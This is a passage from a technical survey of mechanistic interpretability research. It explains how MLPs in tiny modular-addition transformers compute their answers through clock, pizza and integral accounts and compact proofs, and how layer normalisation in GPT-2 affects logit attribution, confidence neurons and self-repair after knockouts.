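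Even on these 60 sequences, the mechanism depends on the architecture. When Adhikari put the two heads in separate layers, the second layer used the first layer's output mainly to decide where to attend. Adhikari suggests that large models may have needlessly complex circuits for a task like this because they have to serve many tasks. If so, that is a reason to expect GPT-2 to use MLPs here even though a specialised model can do without them. The title of the GPT-Neo discussion claims that this model, which is the same size as GPT-2 small, does the task through a composition of MLPs. The discussion contains no analysis to support this, so the claim is only a lead for further research.

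### Do MLPs and their surroundings cancel out?

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, used ordinary text to measure the effect of MLPs, which they call feed-forward networks. An MLP can change the balance of information that attention has brought together at a position. If the vector at the final "to" contains information from both "Mary" and "John", an MLP could amplify one and weaken the other.

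To detect such changes, the researchers split the vector at each position into one part per source token and measured each token's contribution by the length of its part. The activation function's output can't be split this way, so they used integrated gradients, a method that follows the function's slope as its input grows from zero to its actual value and divides the output among the sources. They then ranked the contributions before and after the MLP and scored the change as one minus the rank correlation, so 0 means the order stayed the same. The score for MLPs averaged 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.21 in BERT, which reads text in both directions. The MLPs often strengthened the links between pieces of the same word or between words in a fixed expression.

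But Kobayashi and colleagues also found that later steps undo much of this effect. In most layers, the residual stream that bypasses the MLP is more than twice as long as the MLP's output, so adding the two brings the balance back towards what it was. The next normalisation step reduces the effect further, because MLP outputs have unusually large values in a few dimensions and the learned weights γ tend to be small in those dimensions. When the researchers ignored the 1 per cent of dimensions with the smallest weights, GPT-2's average score dropped from 0.15 to 0.02.

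The cancellation is partial, and it is weaker in GPT-2's early layers, where the bypassing stream is less dominant. The MLP's output also remains in the residual stream, because normalisation in GPT-2 rescales only the copy that the next component reads. Later components with different weights may therefore still use that output.

The measure can also miss important computation in MLPs, because it tracks which tokens the information came from and not what the model has done with it. In the greater-than task, an MLP turns "the start year is 32" into "favour the years after 32". The information still comes from the same token, so the ranking of sources might hardly change. MLPs could therefore score low on this measure and still be essential to a task, as the later MLPs are when GPT-2 chooses between Mary and John.

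## A worked case of explaining an MLP: modular addition

Hanna and colleagues could not explain how GPT-2's neurons compare years. Researchers have got furthest in explaining how neurons compute something with modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Clock time works this way with p = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The models that learn this task are tiny, and researchers can run them on every possible input.

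### Numbers as points on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The model reads two numbers and an equals sign, and at the equals sign it produces a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. It has four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons, but no layer normalisation. The MLP uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The paper is mainly about grokking, in which the model memorised its training examples early on and only much later, rather suddenly, learned to add pairs it had never seen.

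The embedding places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos ka, sin ka). Here k = 2πn/p, and the whole number n, called the frequency, is how many times the circle goes round as a runs from 0 to p. The main model uses five frequencies at once. For each of them, the attention heads and the MLP together compute the cosine and sine of k(a + b), in line with the identity

cos(k(a + b)) = cos ka cos kb − sin ka sin kb

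and its counterpart for the sine. The final matrices then give each candidate answer c a logit of roughly

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(k(a + b − c))

where α_k is a constant for each frequency. Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hardly lower. With five, the waves all peak together only at the right answer.

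This formula explains 95 per cent of the variance in the model's logits. Nanda and colleagues also studied the matrix that leads from the neurons to the logits and found that only ten directions in it matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When they projected the neurons' activations onto these directions, they got approximately multiples of cos(k(a + b)) and sin(k(a + b)), which explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic expression in sines and cosines of one frequency fits the activations well, and replacing the activations with the fitted values raised the model's loss by only 3 per cent. In their abstract, they say they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm".

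### The pizza variant

Attention does part of the work in this model, because a head can multiply one quantity by another when its attention pattern depends on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, took this ability away. They trained similar models modulo 59, some of which had constant attention, so that the heads always gave every position the same weight. Such a head can only add the two numbers' vectors together, and the MLP receives their average:

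½(cos ka + cos kb, sin ka + sin kb) = cos(k(a − b)/2) × (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2))

The average contains the sum a + b, but at half the angle that the output needs. It also carries an unwanted factor, cos(k(a − b)/2), which depends on how far apart the two numbers are and can be negative. The MLP therefore has to double the angle and discard the sign, which no matrix multiplication can do. The resulting logits are

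logit(c) ≈ Σ_k |cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm, because the averages for each answer lie in two opposite slices of the circle. They call the original algorithm the clock. The pizza algorithm works poorly when two numbers lie opposite each other, because their average is the centre of the circle whatever their sum. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the same point as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The trained model showed this weakness. When the researchers kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

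### What running every input leaves open

Both teams established what the MLP does by running it on every pair of numbers, 12,769 pairs in the first case and 3,481 in the second. This is the best possible evidence about the function, because no input is left untested. But the result is a table of outputs, and a formula fitted to the table only summarises it. Neither shows which property of the weights produces these outputs rather than others, or what would go wrong if the weights were different. The method also works only when there are few inputs, and nobody can run a language model on every possible text.

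Zhong and colleagues went somewhat further than the table. They pointed out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so a few ReLU neurons, which can produce absolute values, could double an angle. The arrangement they found in a related model was more complicated. They wrote down the weights of the 44 neurons that serve one circle, plotted the neurons' combined output, and saw that it closely follows 8 cos(2t + 2). This confirms that the neurons double the angle, but the list of weights only restates that part of the MLP and doesn't explain why the 44 terms should add up to a cosine.

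### Each neuron as a rectangle under a curve

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) answered that question for the constant-attention model. Their main model adds modulo 59, has 512 neurons, and uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

Before the ReLU, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the two coordinates in the average above. Any weighted sum of cos s and sin s, where s = k(a + b)/2, is a single shifted wave, so neuron i holds a multiple of cos(s + φ_i), where φ_i is its input phase. After the ReLU, the neuron adds to the logit of each candidate c in proportion to the neuron's output weight for c. These weights also form a wave, cos(kc + ψ_i), where ψ_i is the output phase.

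Yip and colleagues found two regularities in the trained weights. Each neuron works almost entirely at one frequency, the same for its input as for its output. For most neurons, that frequency accounts for more than 96 per cent of the variance in the input and 98 per cent in the output weights. The output phase is also almost exactly twice the input phase. Together, the neurons of frequency k therefore contribute

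|cos(k(a − b)/2)| × Σ_i w_i ReLU(±cos(s + φ_i)) cos(kc + 2φ_i)

to the logit of c, where w_i is the neuron's overall strength and the sign is that of cos(k(a − b)/2).

This sum has the form of a standard method for estimating the area under a curve, which is to cover it with narrow rectangles and add up height times width. Each neuron is one rectangle. Its phase φ_i is its place along the horizontal axis, w_i is its width, and the rest of the term is its height. With more and more neurons spread around the circle, the sum approaches an integral:

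∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is the wave that the output needs. The proof takes a few steps:

1. Substitute θ = s + φ. The integral covers a full circle, so the starting point doesn't matter. The second factor becomes cos(2θ + kc − 2s).
2. Split this factor into cos(kc − 2s) cos 2θ − sin(kc − 2s) sin 2θ.
3. ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ, while sin 2θ changes sign, so the sine part cancels.
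4. What remains is cos(kc − 2s) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, the range where cos θ is positive. That integral is 2/3, and 2s = k(a + b).

The MLP discards the unwanted sign because a minus sign inside the ReLU makes no difference. Shifting φ by π turns −cos into cos and moves 2φ by a full circle, which leaves the other factor unchanged.

For a numerical example, let a + b = 0 and c = 0. The exact value is then 2/3, or 0.667, and the curve is ReLU(cos φ) cos 2φ. With eight evenly spaced neurons, at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, only the neuron at 0° has a non-zero height. Its height is 1 and its width is 2π/8, so the estimate is 0.785, which is 18 per cent too high. Sixteen neurons do better:

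| Phase φ | ReLU(cos φ) | cos 2φ | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22.5° and −22.5° | 0.924 | 0.707 | 0.653 each |
| 45° and −45° | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| 67.5° and −67.5° | 0.383 | −0.707 | −0.271 each |
| the other nine | 0 | varies | 0 |

The heights add up to about 1.765. Multiplied by the width, 2π/16, this gives 0.693, an error of 4 per cent.

The derivation explains why the weights have these patterns, which no table of outputs could do. If the output phase were φ instead of 2φ, the same steps would give a wave that peaks at half of a + b. The doubling of the angle depends on the ReLU cutting off half of each wave. Without the ReLU, the integral of cos θ cos 2θ would run over the whole circle and equal zero.

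### Understanding measured by the cost of a proof

To show that the integral explains the weights and doesn't just happen to fit, Yip and colleagues adopted a standard from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The standard is to prove a statement such as "this model is right on at least 95 per cent of inputs" and count the computation that the proof needs. Running every input proves the exact figure without any understanding of the model, but it takes a great deal of computation. Somebody who knows how the model works can skip most of that. Understanding therefore makes it possible to prove an equally good bound with less computation, or a better bound with the same amount.

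Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small models with one attention head and no MLP, trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models attend much more strongly to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Their true accuracy averages 99.92 per cent. Proving this by running all 16.8 million sequences takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. A proof that treats the QK and OV circuits separately, and uses the finding that the order of the numbers hardly matters, takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. Using the rest of the interpretation reduced the proof to 2²¹ operations but lowered the guarantee to about 70 per cent.

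The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume the worst about anything left unexplained. Researchers must give the unexplained part the values that would do the most damage, rather than the average used in a mean ablation. When several matrices each contain a small unexplained remainder, the proof must also assume that the remainders all reinforce each other, even if they never do so in the real model. Gross and colleagues found that this could make a bound worthless, and they consider it a main obstacle to larger proofs.

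*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it scores an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But a weak bound may mean either that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right and nobody has found a way to rule out unlikely coincidences without much computation.

### The bound for the trained model

Yip and colleagues argue that strong guarantees cannot be obtained while MLPs stay unexplained, and they applied this standard to the MLP. Passing all 3,481 pairs through one of its two weight matrices takes about 228 million multiplications. They wanted a check that uses an amount of computation that grows only with the number of weights, about 65,000 in each matrix.

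The integral makes this possible. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so at any point under a rectangle the height is off by at most twice the distance to that neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases over all the neurons gives a limit on the total error. The numbers a, b and c don't appear in the calculation, so the limit holds for every input at once. The researchers added an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases. The errors below are fractions of the integral's average size:

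| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from running every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guaranteed limit, from the weights alone | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

A limit below 1 is informative because approximating the integral by zero would give an error of 1. The small actual errors are strong evidence that the MLP performs this integration. The guaranteed limit is 11 to 16 times larger than the actual errors, and Yip and colleagues attribute this difference to gaps in their own understanding. Where rectangles overlap in one place and leave a gap next to it, the two errors partly cancel, but the researchers found no computationally efficient way to account for this.

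The guarantee is also limited to part of the model's computation. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the figures cover only the absolute-value half, because the other half integrates to zero. They leave out biases and the paths that bypass the MLP, so they are not enough to show that the model adds correctly. Yip and colleagues list a logit bound with no omissions as future work.

They trained 150 more models from different random starting points. Including the main model, 100 of the 151 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions. The account describes most of these 100 models, since doubling the input phase predicted the output phase well at every frequency in 78 of them. Of the 358 model-frequency pairs in the 100 models, 82 per cent had actual errors below 0.1.

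The evidence that the phases are evenly spread is weaker. In the main model, the gaps between neighbouring phases at frequency 12 average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. If the phases were scattered at random, the standard deviation of the gaps would be about equal to their average, so the neurons cover the circle but are far from evenly spaced. Only 54 of the 100 models had a standard deviation below the average.

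### The second frequency in each neuron

The clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in the main model's logits and the pizza formula 86 per cent. This seemed to contradict the whole account, because constant attention rules out the clock's way of multiplying. For the absolute-value half of the ReLU alone, however, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent and the clock formula 85 per cent. The integral account was therefore right about that half, and something in the other half was changing the total.

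Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weak second wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. Neurons of frequency 12 also respond a little at 24. Those of frequency 22 respond at 15, because 44 and 15 are equivalent modulo 59 for a cosine. The phase of the second wave is twice that of the first, plus π. The same kind of integration shows that it contributes a small multiple of

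−cos(k(a − b)) × cos(k(a + b − c))

When a and b lie opposite each other, the main term nearly vanishes, but cos(k(a − b)) is close to −1, so the second term is positive and favours the right answer. When a and b are close together, the second term slightly reduces a strong signal. The logits therefore depend much less on the distance between the numbers, and so resemble the clock's.

Zhong and colleagues had derived the same expression in 2023 for what they called accompanying pizzas, extra circles in the embedding that compensate for opposite pairs. In their model, removing these circles lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent, so the correction seems to matter more for the right answer's margin than for accuracy. It matters a good deal to anyone who infers mechanisms from outputs, because the formula that best fitted this model's logits belongs to an algorithm that the model doesn't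 use.

### Later work on the same models

The proof standard has since helped researchers assess two incompatible accounts, from earlier studies, of networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as permutations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned both accounts and a new one into proofs. The new account gave tighter bounds with less computation, and the researchers argue that the earlier ones don't fully explain the models.

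McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, studied a broader range of networks, covering MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. They described clock and pizza models as two versions of one strategy. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates that lie close together on its circle, and the overlap between these sets identifies one number. In networks with trained embeddings or several hidden layers, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. McCracken and colleagues deliberately did not examine how the weights compute each activation, which Yip and colleagues had worked out.

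The phase rule also holds in a related kind of network. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines MLPs in which each of the two numbers has its own input phase, and finds that the output phase is the sum of the two. When the input phases are equal, this becomes the doubling rule. Idealised networks built from the phases alone reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, even when the phases came from models that had trained on many wrong labels and scored only 0.40 per cent themselves. This is a demanding test because the trained models couldn't carry out the algorithm.

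Why training produces such weights is a separate question. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), several frequencies compete within each neuron early in training, and their initial strengths and phases determine which one dominates. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work has not fully explained why training on this task favours waves at all.

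### The distance to language models

The integral account explains one kind of MLP, in a model designed with no layer normalisation and with constant attention patterns, so the other two gaps don't arise. It doesn't cover the MLP that Nanda and colleagues studied, because the heads in that model vary their attention and do some of the multiplying. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes the analysis of such networks as recovering the learned algorithm. That is a fair summary of the steps from input to output, but it overstates how well the original model's MLP is understood.

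Yip and colleagues suggest a general method. If researchers can order a layer's neurons along a single variable, so that neighbours respond almost alike, they can replace the sum over neurons with an integral and solve it. In modular addition, that variable is the phase. There is little reason to expect such a variable in a language model, where one MLP layer serves many unrelated purposes. Yip and colleagues also call their approach highly labour-intensive and say it would need automated tools to be practical.

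*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports an attempt to automate proofs about TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories. It starts from a crosscoder, a trained dictionary that describes the activity of many layers with one set of features, and shows how, in principle, to turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. The resulting bound is informative for a single MLP layer but worthless for the whole model, because the errors are too large. This is partly because many features feed into the same neuron, and on average the largest supplies only 30 per cent of the total. A ReLU's output depends on the sum of its inputs, so it can't be worked out one feature at a time. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised the largest feature's share to 80 per cent but made the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations about 20 per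 cent worse.

Other researchers have set more modest goals. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check claims about single circuits, and explicitly does not attempt to verify arbitrary language models from end to end. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) replace proof with estimation, which Gross and colleagues had suggested as a way around worst-case assumptions. They calculate a network's average output from its weights by tracking the statistics of the activations from layer to layer. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this beat random sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. But these networks had random, untrained weights, so they contained no learned algorithm to explain. As of August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still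 describes both proofs and automated verification as limited to small models.

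## Layer normalisation and the error of treating it as constant

Unlike the modular addition models, GPT-2 small applies layer normalisation 25 times, twice in each of its twelve blocks and once before the logits. Many researchers leave it out of their calculations or treat its scale as constant, and later work has measured the resulting errors.

### What folds into the weights

Suppose a component reads the residual stream through a matrix W. It receives

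W LN(x) = W diag(γ) (x − μ)/σ + Wβ

where diag(γ) is a matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since γ and β are the same for every input, a researcher can replace W with W diag(γ) once and add Wβ to the component's constant term. The mean μ depends on x, so it needs a different method. Researchers adjust the weights that write to the stream so that the entries of every component's output average zero. The stream's entries then average zero too, which leaves nothing to subtract. According to *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026), most layer normalisation steps in widely used architectures allow this, and it makes the models 2 to 12 per cent faster. Their outputs stay the same.

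Only the division x/σ remains. Because x has a mean of zero, σ is proportional to its length, so the division gives every vector the same length and preserves only its direction. A component that changes σ therefore rescales what all the other components have added.

Treating σ as constant hardly matters for some purposes. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) notes that σ scales all the contributions to a given reader by the same factor, so it can't change which of them is largest. But along a path through several layers, each layer has its own factor, which varies with the input, so the strength of the whole path becomes uncertain. A head's keys also come from many positions, each with its own σ, so normalisation can affect which position gets the highest attention score.

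### Two measures of a component's effect

Let r be the final state of the residual stream, c the output of one component, and w the vector that converts the normalised stream into the logit of a particular token. Direct logit attribution estimates the component's contribution by using the scale recorded on the intact run:

DLA(c) = w · c / σ(r)

Baroni and colleagues compare this with the true direct effect, which is how much of the logit disappears if one subtracts c from r and recomputes the final normalisation:

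DE(c) = w · r / σ(r) − w · (r − c) / σ(r − c)

Neither measure includes the component's influence on later components. Subtracting one from the other gives the error of the estimate:

DLA(c) − DE(c) = [w · (r − c) / σ(r − c)] × [1 − σ(r − c)/σ(r)]

The first bracket is the logit that remains without the component, and the second is the fraction by which σ shrinks when the component is removed. The error therefore depends heavily on what the other components write to the residual stream.

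In a two-dimensional example with RMSNorm, component A writes (3, 0), component B writes (0, 4), and the output reads only the first coordinate, so w = (1, 0). The stream is (3, 4), its scale is √((9 + 16)/2) = 3.54, and the logit is 3/3.54 = 0.85. Without B, the stream is (3, 0), its scale is √(9/2) = 2.12, and the logit rises to 1.41.

| Component | Direct logit attribution | Logit without it | True direct effect |
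|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| B | 0 | 1.414 | −0.566 |

B adds nothing in the direction that determines the logit, so its attribution is zero. It still lowers the logit by 0.57, because it makes the vector longer and layer normalisation divides A's contribution by that length.

Direct logit attribution remains popular partly because its values sum to the logit, which is 0.85 in the example. Computing a single component's true direct effect takes little compute, since only the last normalisation and the conversion to logits have to run again. But the true effects don't divide the logit into parts in the same way, and in the example they sum to 0.28.

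Baroni and colleagues computed both measures for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, for the logit of the correct next token. The average gap between the measures was 49 per cent of the average size of the true effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 66 per cent.

This figure may not apply to the logit difference in the indirect object task. A change that raises every token's logit equally does not affect the probabilities. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, exclude such changes by subtracting the average logit, a step that is missing from Baroni and colleagues' formulas. The logit difference excludes them automatically. If removing a head shrinks σ by 2 per cent and leaves a logit difference of 3, the error is 0.06. That is trivial for a head whose effect is 1, but larger than the effect of a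 head that contributes 0.03. The error could therefore change the ranking of minor heads, but probably not that of the most important ones. This fits Wang and colleagues' remark that their plots looked similar when they approximated the final normalisation.

### Taking normalisation out of GPT-2

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) tests whether a language model needs the division by σ. In GPT-2 small, σ varies little except at the first token and the end-of-text marker, whose vectors are much longer. Heimersheim therefore tried replacing σ with a constant, its average over some sample texts. Replacing it everywhere at once damaged the model beyond repair, and its prediction loss, normally about 3, stayed far above 20 or became undefined. Replacing it in one place at a time, with a little training in between, worked. The final loss was 3.000, against 2.966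 for a model that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For GPT-2 small, the schedule was as follows:

1. Train for 20 steps, of about half a million tokens each, with normalisation intact.
2. Replace σ at the input of the first block's MLP with its current average and keep that number from then on. Train for two steps, then do the same in the next block, and so on through all twelve.
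3. Repeat this for the inputs to the queries and keys, and then for the inputs to the values.
4. At step 104, replace σ in the final normalisation. Continue training until step 300.

They also added a penalty for differences in σ between positions, measured just before the final normalisation. An early version without this penalty worked on GPT-2 small but failed on larger models. Even with the penalty, training sometimes collapsed, most often while they were removing normalisation from the value inputs.

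As a control, they gave each original model the same amount of training without removing anything. The table compares the two versions' loss on OpenWebText, the collection used for the extra training, and on a filtered part of the Pile, a more varied collection.

| GPT-2 model | OpenWebText, with normalisation | OpenWebText, without | Filtered Pile, with normalisation | Filtered Pile, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
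| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing layer normalisation raised the loss by 0.01 to 0.07. On the filtered Pile, the increase over the original models was 0.03 to 0.10, because the extra training itself raised the loss there. Training for longer didn't close the gap to the control, so normalisation seems to bring a small, lasting benefit.

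The filter matters for GPT-2 XL. It excludes texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as tabs and certain control characters. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without normalisation had a mean loss of 130 but a median of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Three of the 10,000 texts caused the high mean. In one of them, a C++ header file, the loss on single tokens rose from about 30 at the first tabs to more than a million. This is probably because division by σ limits the size of every component's input, while division by a constant lets an unusually long vector grow from layer to layer.

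This failure is avoidable. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, blended normalisation into a fixed scaling everywhere at once:

output = g × (normalised vector) + (1 − g) × (vector times a constant)

(The formula omits γ and β.) They lowered g smoothly from 1 to 0 during training. Their GPT-2 XL without any normalisation had a mean loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* reports that loss rose by only 0.0087 after all 25 normalisation steps were removed from a model of GPT-2's scale with a different attention function. So a trained model at this scale can learn to do almost as well without normalisation.

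### Exact attribution, but no better attribution patching

When σ is constant, direct logit attribution and the true direct effect have the same formula, which is why Baroni and colleagues measured an error of 0 per cent in GPT-2 small without normalisation. The control had an error of 58 per cent, so the extra training alone did not reduce the error.

They expected a similar gain for attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a prompt that leads to a wrong answer, inserts one activation recorded on a prompt that leads to the right answer, and measures how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every activation tested. Attribution patching estimates all the changes together from the slope of the output:

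estimated change = (slope of the output with respect to the activation) · (new activation − old activation)

The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly between the two activations. Neel Nanda, who proposed the method, suspected that layer normalisation caused much of its error in the residual stream. Normalisation removes the effect of lengthening the residual stream vector without changing its direction, so the slope along the vector is zero. The slope in other directions changes as the vector turns.

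Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 indirect object prompts, patching the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 small. Attribution patching was no more accurate in the model without normalisation than in the control. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. They conclude that the errors probably come from the model's other nonlinearities.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) got much better estimates from the original GPT-2 small by treating σ as a constant when they computed the slope. They did the same with the factor by which each neuron's activation function multiplies its input. On 100 pairs of indirect object prompts, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.753 to 0.968 for the residual stream and from 0.195 to 0.992 for MLP outputs, but fell slightly for attention outputs, from 0.979 to 0.962.

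These results come from making both changes together, so they don't show how much each contributed. Baroni and colleagues' result suggests that the activation functions matter more, though the two experiments are not equivalent, because Baroni and colleagues removed the division from the model, while the experiment here kept it and left it out only when calculating the slope.

### Neurons that work through the scale

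Component B in the two-dimensional example has real counterparts in the last MLP layer of many language models. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons there with very large output weights and almost no direct influence on which token the model predicts. Training usually penalises large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that they work through the final normalisation. Researchers call them confidence neurons or entropy neurons, where entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over tokens.

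The matrix that converts GPT-2 small's final vector into logits has 768 input dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues decomposed it and found that roughly the last dozen directions have almost no effect on any logit. Confidence neurons write almost entirely in these directions. Their output lengthens the vector, which raises σ and shrinks all the logits by the same factor, so the model becomes less confident but its top token stays the same. If σ doubles, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

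To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set single neurons to their average activation, once with σ free to change and once with σ frozen. They compared six confidence neurons with 100 random neurons from the same layer, on 25,600 tokens of text. Freezing σ made no significant difference for the random neurons, but for the confidence neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect on the loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. The researchers found such neurons in seven models, the largest being Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. When a text repeats an earlier sequence and induction heads predict its continuation, these neurons lower the model's confidence, which limits the loss if the actual continuation differs.

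Direct logit attribution would give these neurons scores near zero, so an analysis that relied on it would leave them out of any circuit, however much they affected the probabilities. The omission matters less when explaining which name GPT-2 ranks higher, because a change of scale can widen or narrow the gap between two names but can hardly reverse it.

Some later evidence suggests that confidence neurons also influence the choice of answer. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines cases where the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Ablating these neurons switched the model from one source to the other more often than ablating random neurons did. Rescaling all the logits together can't change the top answer, so the small part of the neurons' output that reaches the logits may be responsible.

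Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism in their models without normalisation. Their GPT-2 medium still has the same confidence neurons, with the same large weights, but ablating the three strongest no longer changes its loss. The model is also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034.

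The disabled neurons are only part of the reason. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest confidence neurons in the GPT-2 small control, its entropy matched that of the model without normalisation, but a loss gap of about 0.06 remained.

Kanavalau and colleagues suggest another possible cause. With a final normalisation, lengthening the last vector doesn't change the logits, so training can't reduce the loss that way. Without one, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 lowers the loss whenever the right token already has the highest logit, so training pushes the logits up. In their small models, a penalty that kept the length of the last vector near a fixed target largely stopped this growth. Their most stable models kept only the final normalisation, but that is the step that makes direct logit attribution inexact.

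### Repair after a knockout

Normalisation also distorts knockouts. When researchers remove a component, the model often loses less than the component seemed to contribute, an effect known as self-repair. Part of it comes from other components that change their behaviour, such as the backup heads in the indirect object circuit. Rushing and Nanda found that part of it needs no response from any component. If removing a head changes the final scale from σ to σ′, the logit of the correct token changes by

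Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × logit + (σ/σ′) × ΔDLA

where ΔDLA is the change in the head's direct logit attribution. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's attribution falls from 0.5 to 0, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2 per cent change in scale has offset more than half of the loss.

Components tend to write in similar directions, especially when several of them raise the same token's logit, so removing one usually shortens their sum and shrinks the scale. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, Rushing and Nanda removed a last-layer head on the 2 per cent of tokens where it contributed most. The final scale fell on 91 per cent of these tokens under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation. The last layer's heads and MLP run in parallel in this model, so only the final normalisation can compensate for the loss of such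 a head. For one head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it.

Rushing and Nanda put the role of normalisation at about 30 per cent, but describe this figure in two ways. In one passage, they limit the value for each token to between 0 and 100 per cent and find that the change in scale makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. In another, the change in scale accounts for up to 30 per cent of all self-repair. They advise readers to take the number as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise measurement.

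Knocking out all three Name Movers in the indirect object circuit did little harm, and other heads must have supplied most of the compensation. Rescaling can't be the main reason, because a slightly smaller σ enlarges whatever logit difference is left but can't replace the contribution of the three heads that normally do most to create that difference.

To avoid this distortion, Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing normalisation during a knockout or not using zero ablation. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) freeze normalisation when computing slopes. They argue that an ordinary slope includes the compensation by σ and so makes important components look weak. Without the freeze, their method usually ranked the most important words in a prompt less accurately. On a set of yes-or-no questions,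 the score for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters fell from 0.69 to 0.36. But for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the same measure improved without the freeze on five of six datasets, although a second measure mostly got worse.

Freezing σ is sometimes the better choice because it measures how much a component's output counts at the scale the model actually used. A researcher can reasonably freeze σ to find out which heads supported "Mary", but needs to recompute it to predict the effect of deleting a head.

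### The model without normalisation as a stand-in

Heimersheim argues that, since a model can perform so well without normalisation, the common practice of treating σ as constant "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". Later results support only the narrower claim that a model can learn to work without dividing by σ. The original GPT-2 models do use this division, since both their confidence neurons and the direct effects of their heads depend on it.

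The practice Heimersheim defends is also milder than the change made in the retrained models. Direct logit attribution and attribution graphs with frozen denominators both use the value of σ recorded on the prompt under study. Using that value reproduces the model's output exactly as long as nothing else changes. The retrained models use a constant averaged over many texts, and putting that constant everywhere in the original model breaks it.

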